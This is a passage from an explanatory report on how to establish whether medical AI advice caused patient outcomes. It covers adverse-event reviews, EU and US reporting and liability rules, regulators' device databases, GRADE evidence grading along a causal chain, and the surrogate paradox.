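Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the visits with harmful advice, and the paper reports that no patient was harmed as a result. It gives no details of individual cases and treats the reporting of any adverse events as beyond its scope. Finding no harm among the 67 patients whose notes contained the harmful advice is compatible with a true rate of harm of up to about 4%. By comparison, treatment later failed for about 2% of all patients at the clinics.

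The later trial of AI Consult reviewed 33 serious adverse events (27 hospitalizations and six deaths). A study physician examined each case first, and an independent panel then made the final decision about its cause. Agweyu and colleagues report that none was causally linked to the AI. About half of the patients had seen officers without the tool, so it was almost certain in advance that their events would not be linked to it.

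The trial's statistics are too imprecise to check the panel's judgment on the rest. The adjusted odds ratio for hospitalization or death was 0.77, which favored the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94. If the true odds ratio were 1.94, the AI would have caused at least 48% of the 14 serious events in the AI group, or about 7. Nothing suggests that it caused that many, but the case reviews are the only evidence that it caused fewer.

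### When the law requires a report

Regulators deliberately use broad causal tests so that they hear about possible harm early enough to look for a pattern. They don't wait for an estimate of the probability of necessity.

| Rule | Causal test for harm to health | When it applies to AI in medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An incident or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm | High-risk rules start on 2 August 2028, and device law takes priority for harm to health |
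| EU Medical Device Regulation | An incident directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to death or a serious deterioration in health | Now |
| US device reporting rules | The device was or may have been a factor in a death or serious injury | Now |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect caused the damage, with presumptions that help the claimant | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

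Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities about serious incidents, which the Act defines as including those the system leads to "directly or indirectly". Covering indirect incidents matters because AI advice almost always affects patients through someone else's decision. A provider must report once it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident.

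The EU AI Act will have little effect on reports of harm from medical AI for some time. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. But amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. For medical devices, Article 73 also requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers harm to health. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend both the device rules and the Annex I list, so the division between the AI Act and device law may change again.

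Device law is the main route for reports in Europe, and it covers more than the AI Act because it includes incidents that might have led to harm. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national regulators, gives examples of indirect harm that include a misdiagnosis, a delayed diagnosis and the absence of treatment, as reproduced by Casus Consulting. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reports that the group regards misdiagnoses caused by faulty laboratory tests as harmful because of the medical decisions that follow. British guidance takes the same approach to software. According to RAPS, a manufacturer may have to report a tool that fails to alert a clinician when a patient's mental health crosses a set threshold.

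A report still requires an incident, such as a malfunction, a loss of performance or inadequate instructions. The software's failure to detect the nodule might qualify, but a correct flag would not, even though that patient's diagnosis was just as late. The European rules for laboratory tests also exempt expected errors that the manufacturer has documented and quantified, so individual reports leave out patients who get a wrong result from a test of known accuracy.

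US federal regulations count a device as having "caused or contributed" to a death or serious injury if it "was or may have been a factor", including through user error. A radiologist's misunderstanding of a risk score could therefore be reportable. Under these regulations, submitting a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm. But US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device, mainly software whose reasoning a clinician can independently review, so nobody has to report harm from it under these rules. Kenya's regulator likewise decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

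### Presumptions of causation in the new liability directive

Compensation requires a stronger link between the AI and the harm than reporting does. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Under the directive, an injured patient has to prove that the product was defective, that the patient suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the older rules still cover earlier products.

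Courts must presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. They must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The directive's introductory text gives the example of a patient who could prove the causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to by a court, the court must presume that the product was defective, so a missing log could count against the manufacturer. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

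The directive also requires a different comparison, with what would have happened if the software had not been defective. A case review might instead consider what would have happened with no software at all. Suppose a defect made the software miss the nodule, and the radiologist would have missed it unaided. Removing the software would have changed nothing, but software without the defect would have flagged the nodule, so the defect could still have caused the harm. The patient would first have to show that the software was defective, and a single miss may not be a defect if the software works as well as people are entitled to expect.

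A radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient if the defect was also a cause. National law still governs claims against the radiologist or the hospital. The Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made causation easier to prove in fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What regulators' databases contain

Even under broad reporting rules, few reports contain enough information to determine whether an AI contributed. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, examined 429 American reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI. Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

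*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 266 events from the same database, the US Food and Drug Administration's MAUDE. Actual harm was reported in 16% of them. Most events (82%) involved problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images. Only 7% involved how people used the device, but those were about four times as likely to have harmed someone. Reporting is voluntary for clinicians, and a doctor who follows bad advice may never learn it was wrong, so the true share of such cases could be much higher.

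Kale and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, planned a review of American, British and Australian reports and expected to find especially low reporting of indirect harm, citing a culture of not reporting and a failure to recognize that a device was involved. The software's possible role in the second nodule patient's case would be easy to overlook, because a doctor who finds a tumor twenty months after a scan on which the software flagged nothing has little reason to think of the software.

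## Grading the strength of each link

Hospitals and researchers often have evidence that regulators' databases lack, but their logs, attestations and trials vary greatly in strength. An evidence grade is a stated level of confidence that a link, or the whole chain, is causal. Each grade has to apply to a specific claim, because a hospital may have excellent evidence that radiologists open the AI's output but almost none that patients live longer because of it.

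### How GRADE rates certainty

Guideline panels and systematic reviewers commonly use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* defines certainty in GRADE as reviewers' confidence that an estimated effect represents the true one. GRADE has four levels, worded here as in *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, a review that uses them.

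| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect lies close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could differ substantially |
| Low | The true effect may differ substantially from the estimate |
| Very low | The true effect probably differs substantially from the estimate |

Under the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, reviewers rate the evidence for each important outcome separately. A claim that the evidence for an AI product is moderate therefore means little without a named outcome.

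*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives randomized trials a starting grade of high and all other studies of treatments a starting grade of low, because groups that were not randomized may still differ after statistical adjustment. Reviewers then lower the grade for any of five reasons.

| Reason for lowering a grade | What it means | Example with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in a study's design or conduct distort its result | Doctors in the control group learn from the AI |
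| Imprecision | The study has too few events to pin down the effect | The Kenyan trial's result fits both a large benefit and a slight harm |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree and nobody can explain why | One tool finds more disease and another doesn't |
| Indirectness | The studies answer a somewhat different question | A scan request stands in for a death prevented |
| Publication bias | Unfavorable results stay unpublished | A vendor publishes only its successful pilots |

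Reviewers can raise the grade of a non-randomized study if the effect is large, if a higher dose has a larger effect, or if the remaining confounding would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. These reasons seldom apply to AI advice, which has no dose and usually has small effects. The third could apply if patients with alerts were sicker than the comparison group but still died less often.

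A study without a comparison group is almost always rated very low. Guyatt and colleagues make an exception for harms that hardly ever occur without the treatment. Among more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy, the bowel was perforated in 0.85 per 1,000. Perforation is so rare without a recent colonoscopy that this figure needs no control group. Late cancer diagnoses often happen without any AI, so the exception doesn't apply to them.

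GRADE also leaves room for judgment. Guyatt and colleagues cite reviews that differed on whether one, two or three flaws put a study at high risk of bias. Two careful teams could therefore give the same AI study different grades.

### Indirectness along a chain

Of the five reasons to lower a grade, indirectness is the most important for a causal chain, since studies of the chain's early links don't measure patients' health. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines indirectness as a mismatch between the question and the best available evidence, which may concern different patients, treatments, comparisons or outcomes. It advises lowering the grade only if the mismatch is likely to change the effect.

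Surrogate outcomes often justify lowering the grade, by two levels for the worst surrogates, but differences between patients seldom do. For example, in patients with kidney failure, a drug's effect on blood calcium and phosphate is very indirect evidence about broken bones, so the grade drops two levels. It may drop only one level for the drug's effect on bone density. By the same reasoning, evidence about requests for repeat lung scans would deserve a bigger deduction than evidence about the stage of the cancers found.

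A change in technology can also make evidence indirect. Guyatt and colleagues describe panels on diabetes devices that had to either exclude studies of obsolete glucose monitors or include them at a lower grade. Anyone using the MASAI trial to judge a newer version of the mammography software it tested has the same choice.

Whether low use of a tool makes a trial's evidence indirect depends on the decision being made. In the NordICC trial, inviting people to a colonoscopy prevented about 2 bowel cancers per 1,000 people over ten years. An analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated that having the colonoscopy prevented about 6 per 1,000. The smaller figure is direct evidence for a health service planning to send invitations, but indirect evidence for a person deciding whether to accept one. Similarly, a trial in which doctors ignored most AI advice is direct evidence for a hospital whose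 doctors would probably ignore most of it too.

In *GRADE guidelines*, Schünemann, Mustafa and colleagues (2019) explain how to rate evidence joined from several studies. Their example is a World Health Organization panel that compared two screening tests for precancerous changes of the cervix. If 2% of a million women have these changes, the more sensitive test finds 19,000 of the 20,000 cases, and strong evidence supports that figure. But the evidence that freezing the abnormal tissue works came from observational studies with a high risk of bias, and the panel rated it very low. It gave the same rating to the evidence on every outcome it considered, including cancer and death.

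Schünemann and colleagues prefer to give the overall evidence the grade of its weakest critical step. Whether a step is critical depends on how often the outcome occurs and how much it matters. The alternative is to list a grade for each step and give no overall grade. They also say that a panel can recommend a new test without examining the later steps if the test sorts patients in the same way as the old one and is cheaper or easier. This might apply to software that replaces one of two readers and flags the same patients, but not to software that finds extra nodules.

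### The October 2026 review of AI in primary care

In *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, Jain, Wu and Wang (2026) used GRADE to rate the evidence on AI advice. They searched for studies published from 2011 to 2025 in which clinicians used decision support with real patients. Of the 24 that qualified, 14 tested software with fixed rules and 10 tested AI. Six of the AI studies were randomized trials. Jain and colleagues had some concerns about bias in all six trials and serious concerns about bias in the other four studies.

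| Outcome group | Evidence | Main results | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| New diagnoses | 2 trials, 22,641 and 5,325 patients | ECG software raised diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1%; a dementia marker used alone did not raise diagnoses | Low |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 2 studies, 253 skin lesions and 277 people | AUC of 0.96 for melanoma and 0.80 for glaucoma | Low |
| Clinicians' time | 1 survey, 28 clinicians | Estimated time to review a record of 3.5 minutes with AI and 11.3 without it | Very low |
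| Outcomes that matter to patients | 2 trials, 184 children and 724 adults | No demonstrated benefit | Low |

The trials of new diagnoses lost one level because their results were inconsistent and another because a diagnosis is not a health benefit. The accuracy studies also lost one level for indirectness and another for bias. In the glaucoma study, for example, only 277 of the 414 participants had images the software could analyze. The clinicians in the survey estimated their own time, and a third of those asked did not reply.

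Neither trial that measured patient outcomes showed a benefit. In one, 12% of children whose clinicians had the software had asthma attacks, compared with 15% of the others (odds ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.96). In the other, software suggested physiotherapy for muscle and joint pain based on similar past cases. About 55% of patients in each group felt better after 12 weeks, but fewer in the AI group had an important improvement in function (59.7%, compared with 70.3%). The physiotherapists used the tool mainly to confirm what they already did.

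The "low" grade for the conclusion that AI may make little or no difference to patients' outcomes in these two settings may be too high. The asthma result is compatible with either a large reduction in attacks or a near doubling of the odds. Jain and colleagues deducted one level for imprecision, but it would be easy to defend deducting a second, which would make the grade "very low". The review covers only primary care, and its search ended before the Kenyan trial of AI Consult appeared in 2026.

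Jain and colleagues did not grade the evidence on changes in care, because the studies measured things too different to combine, such as prescriptions of HIV prevention drugs and the success of urinary infection treatment. Their support-impact-outcome framework separates the model's output, the support clinicians receive, the changes in care and the patients' outcomes, and each step from one stage to the next needs its own evidence. The framework puts decisions and care in one stage, so it would not show when a radiologist requests a scan that nobody books.

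The 10 studies can't form a chain, because those that tested different stages also tested different tools on different patients. Neither the evidence that ECG software finds weak hearts nor the evidence about asthma attacks shows whether the patients with newly diagnosed weak hearts lived longer.

### A ranking of outcomes, and the missing scale

Kirchhoff and colleagues rank outcomes instead of assigning grades. They consider proximal outcomes the easiest to attribute to the AI. Intermediate outcomes, such as the time to treatment, require better linkage of records and adjustment for circumstances, and distal outcomes need a strong study design.

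The ranking is a sensible guide to difficulty, but it can't replace a grade because it ranks outcomes, not studies. Clinicians were equally likely to give early treatment to children at risk of septic shock whether or not they saw the AI's predictions, even though early treatment is a proximal outcome. The randomized Taiwanese trial of ECG alerts gives better evidence about deaths than most logs give about test orders, even though death is a more distal outcome.

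Kirchhoff and colleagues state that nobody has validated the ranking or the wider framework. The framework scores each use of AI from 1 to 5 on four features, such as the severity of the disease, and a score of 4 or more triggers extra measurement. Two team members scored four example uses and settled their differences by discussion, which is too small a test to measure agreement between raters. The team chose the threshold of 4 as a practical starting point, without data to calibrate it.

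No validated scale appears to exist for grading how far an AI recommendation caused an outcome. Kirchhoff and colleagues compared their proposal with six established guidelines for reporting or appraising medical AI studies, including CONSORT-AI for trials and DECIDE-AI for early evaluations, and none of the six grades attribution. GRADE has been tested far more widely, but it rates average effects in groups of patients. The drug-reaction scales rate single patients but fit AI advice badly. Even for drugs, assessors often reach different results with such methods, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*.

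To validate a scale, researchers would check that different raters give the same case the same grade and that the grades match known answers. Those answers could come from trials with silent alerts. Raters would see only the records of patients whose alerts were visible and estimate how many actions the alerts caused. Researchers would then compare these estimates with the excess fraction from the trial.

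### What each method can establish

GRADE's starting levels can be used to compare the methods when the question is whether the AI had an effect. For the first two links, the question is only whether something happened, and a reliable record can show that without a comparison group. The last column gives the highest grade each method would normally reach for an effect.

| Method | Link it can support | What it can establish at best | Grade for an effect |
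|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Output produced, output seen | The software displayed its advice and somebody opened it | None, because a log has no comparison |
| Attestation | Decision changed | A clinician believes the advice mattered; plans saved before and after show what changed | Very low from memory, low from paired plans |
| Time window | Decision changed | An action followed the advice, and how many such actions there were | Very low without a background rate |
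| Trial emulation | Health changed | Patients whose clinicians responded did better than similar patients, as far as the records show | Low |
| Natural experiment | Decision, care or health changed | Outcomes shifted at the alert threshold or the switch-on date | Low |
| Randomized trial | Decision, care or health changed | Showing the advice had a certain average effect | High |
| Case review | Any link, for one patient | The AI could not have caused the outcome, or may have | None, because it covers one patient |

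GRADE probably undervalues some natural experiments. Stanford's deterioration alert went off at a fixed score, which removes much of the confounding that leads GRADE users to start observational evidence at low certainty. But GRADE's reasons for raising a grade concern the pattern of the results, so a good design doesn't raise it. A reader could reasonably trust the Stanford result more than a before-and-after comparison with the same grade.

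Logs and case reviews are also more useful than the last column suggests, because they can refute a link.

### The nodule example, link by link

To illustrate the grades, suppose the hospital that scanned the invented patient wants to know whether its nodule software prevents deaths from lung cancer. It has a complete log of the software's outputs and who opened them. It has also compared requests for repeat scans, completed scans and cancer stages before and after it installed the software, alongside the same figures from a similar hospital without it.

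| Link | Grade | Reason | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output produced | High | The log has the time, version and result of every run | Nothing more is needed |
| Output seen | Moderate | Radiologists opened most results, but may not have noticed every flag | A required response to each flag |
| Decision changed | Low | Requests for repeat scans rose more than at the other hospital, but the hospitals may differ in other ways | Hiding the flags on a random half of scans |
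| Care changed | Low | Completed scans rose too, with the same weakness | Following the same randomized patients until the scan |
| Health changed | Very low | More cancers were found early, but nobody has counted deaths, and some early cancers may have been harmless | Counting deaths in a large randomized trial |

The last three links start at a grade of low because nobody randomized the hospitals. The final link is graded one level lower because cancer stage is only a surrogate for survival.

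By the weakest-link rule, the evidence that the software prevents deaths is graded very low. A better log might raise the grade for "output seen" but not this overall grade, so it would be a poor use of money if the hospital cares only about this claim. A trial that hid flags would still be worth running, because if it showed that the flags don't change radiologists' requests, the hospital could stop before paying for years of follow-up.

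These grades concern the software's average effect. The invented patient never had the repeat scan, which is strong evidence against the fourth link in this case. Better grades for the other links could not show that the software's advice benefited the patient.

### How uncertainty builds up

The weakest-link rule sets an upper limit on the grade, and the real certainty may be well below it. If each of the five links has a 90% chance of being real, the chance that all five are real is at most 90%, and how far it falls below that depends on how their failures are related.

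| How the links are related | Chance that all five are real |
|---|---|
| They all hold or all fail together | 90% |
| Each is independent of the others | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 59% |
| No two ever fail together | 100% − (5 × 10%) = 50% |

The weakest-link rule gives 90%, while multiplying the probabilities of the links gives 59%. The multiplication assumes that the links are independent only if each 90% was estimated without considering the other links. If each 90% is instead the probability that a link is real given that the earlier links are real, the 59% holds without that assumption.

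GRADE's levels are not percentages and can't be multiplied, so giving a chain the lowest grade among its links is a practical substitute. However, a chain of five moderate links then gets the same grade as a single moderate link. If moderate meant an 80% chance that a link is real, five independent links would have only a 33% chance of all being real. A long chain therefore deserves less trust than its grade suggests.

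The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel that advises on screening and other preventive care, relies more on judgment. According to the USPSTF's *Procedure Manual Section 6. Methods for Arriving at a Recommendation*, a clear gap in the chain makes the certainty of the whole "low". The panel also considers whether the studies concern similar patients, treatments and outcomes, and whether the results make sense together, rather than just adding up the ratings of the separate questions. For cognitive impairment screening, it found adequate evidence that some treatments improved some measures, but it judged the evidence of benefit inadequate, partly because there was little evidence that the improvements mattered clinically.

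### Sound links that make a harmful chain

Even perfect knowledge of each link's average effect may not give the right answer for the whole chain. In the most troubling case, which researchers call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves an early result, and improving that result helps patients on average, but the treatment harms them. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats an invented example about a drug for irregular heartbeat, in which the good outcome can be taken to be survival.

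| | 70% of patients | 30% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat controlled without the drug | 2% | 98% |
| Heartbeat controlled with the drug | 99% | 79% |
| Survival if the heartbeat is not controlled | 98% | 0% |
| Survival if the heartbeat is controlled | 99% | 98% |

The drug lowers survival by 5 percentage points, even though it raises the share of patients with a controlled heartbeat by 62 points and control raises survival by 30 points. Multiplying those two effects predicts a gain of about 19 points. The prediction is wrong because almost everyone who gains control would have survived anyway, while some of the patients who need control lose it.

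*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a heart drug that was approved after it reduced dangerous heart rhythms, which are associated with cardiac death. Later trials found significantly more cardiac deaths among patients taking it. AI advice could fail in the same way. Nodule software might lead to many more repeat scans for people with harmless nodules but fail to flag a few dangerous ones, which would reassure radiologists about them. Patients would get more scans on average, and scans would help on average, but more patients could die.

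Yin and colleagues show that multiplying the average effects is valid if the treatment works only through the early result and no hidden factor influences both the early result and the outcome. If such a factor may exist, their test can still rule out the paradox when the early result has a large enough effect on the outcome. One sufficient threshold is the share of treated patients without the good early result plus the share of untreated patients with both the good early result and the good outcome. In the example, this is 7.0% + 30.2% = 37.2%. The early result's effect is 30.1 percentage points, so the test can't rule out the paradox.

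A treatment can also affect patients by a route that bypasses the early result. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of a cancer drug that shrinks tumors but has lethal side effects. For AI advice, the other route might be the time radiologists spend on false alarms.

*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more cautious measure of how well an early result stands in for a late one. Because many patterns of individual effects can fit the same trial data, the method scores the early result under the least favorable pattern it considers. The score falls toward zero if the data are compatible with early and late effects in opposite directions.

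### When direct evidence overrides the chain

A trial that measures patients' health avoids these problems because its result includes the AI's effects through every route, even unknown ones. USPSTF therefore considers direct evidence first and examines the links only if that evidence is not good enough. The Taiwanese ECG trial is evidence that the alerts reduced deaths, even though nobody can fully explain how. A large, well-run trial that found no benefit would outweigh five well-supported links.

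Direct evidence doesn't always deserve a higher grade than indirect evidence. In a paper on indirectness, Guyatt and colleagues describe reviewers who compared two types of artificial heart valve for patients on dialysis. Direct comparisons provided very low-certainty evidence about bleeding. One type of valve requires long-term blood thinners, so the reviewers turned to five randomized trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other patients. Bleeding was about three times as common with warfarin, and the reviewers rated this indirect evidence as moderate certainty. Similarly, a small trial of nodule software with a handful of deaths could be less informative than a good chain of indirect evidence.

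### Weak sources that share an error

Hospitals often have several weak sources of evidence that agree, such as clinicians' attestations, a time window, and a comparison between patients whose alerts clinicians acted on and patients whose alerts they did not. This agreement is weaker evidence if the sources could all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose an alert has an even chance of working, and three sources of evidence would each suggest a benefit 80% of the time if it works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. One favorable result doubles the odds that the alert works. If the sources' errors are independent, three favorable results raise the odds from even to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If the sources always give the same result, perhaps because each mistakes doctors' own suspicions for the effect of the alert, the second and third add nothing, and the odds are only 2 to 1, a probability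 of 67%.

Sources of evidence are more convincing together if their weaknesses differ, as with a threshold comparison at one hospital and a staged rollout at another. In the Oxford heart failure study, four statistical methods all wrongly made digoxin look harmful, probably because they relied on the same incomplete records.

### Whether only a trial can justify a causal claim

The case for requiring trials is strongest when the outcome is death. AI advice usually changes mortality by a few percentage points at most, and unrecorded differences between patients can easily have effects of that size. In the TREWS study, an unrecorded factor of moderate strength could explain the whole result.

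Some causal claims don't need a trial. If software wrote a tenfold overdose into an order and a nurse gave it, the hospital could establish what caused the overdose without randomizing anyone, because that exact error almost never happens otherwise. Trials can also be impractical, since detecting a small benefit may take more than 100,000 patients per group, and the software may change before the results arrive. For drugs, trial emulations have agreed well with the original trials when their designs closely matched.

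Kirchhoff and colleagues list trials, controlled before-and-after studies, interrupted time series and registry studies among the designs for establishing cause.

The disagreement is mostly about whether the effect is larger than any plausible bias, and whether anyone knows why some patients got the advice and others didn't. Observational evidence can justify a causal claim when the answer to either question is clearly yes. The answer can be a clear yes for the early links, where advice sometimes multiplies the rate of an action several times, and for alerts that go off at a fixed threshold, but it seldom is for deaths. The Kaiser Permanente program is probably the best non-randomized case, because mortality fell among patients who reached the alert threshold but hardly changed among those who didn't. Even so, the reduction was only 16%, and the researchers found little change in treatment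 that could explain it.
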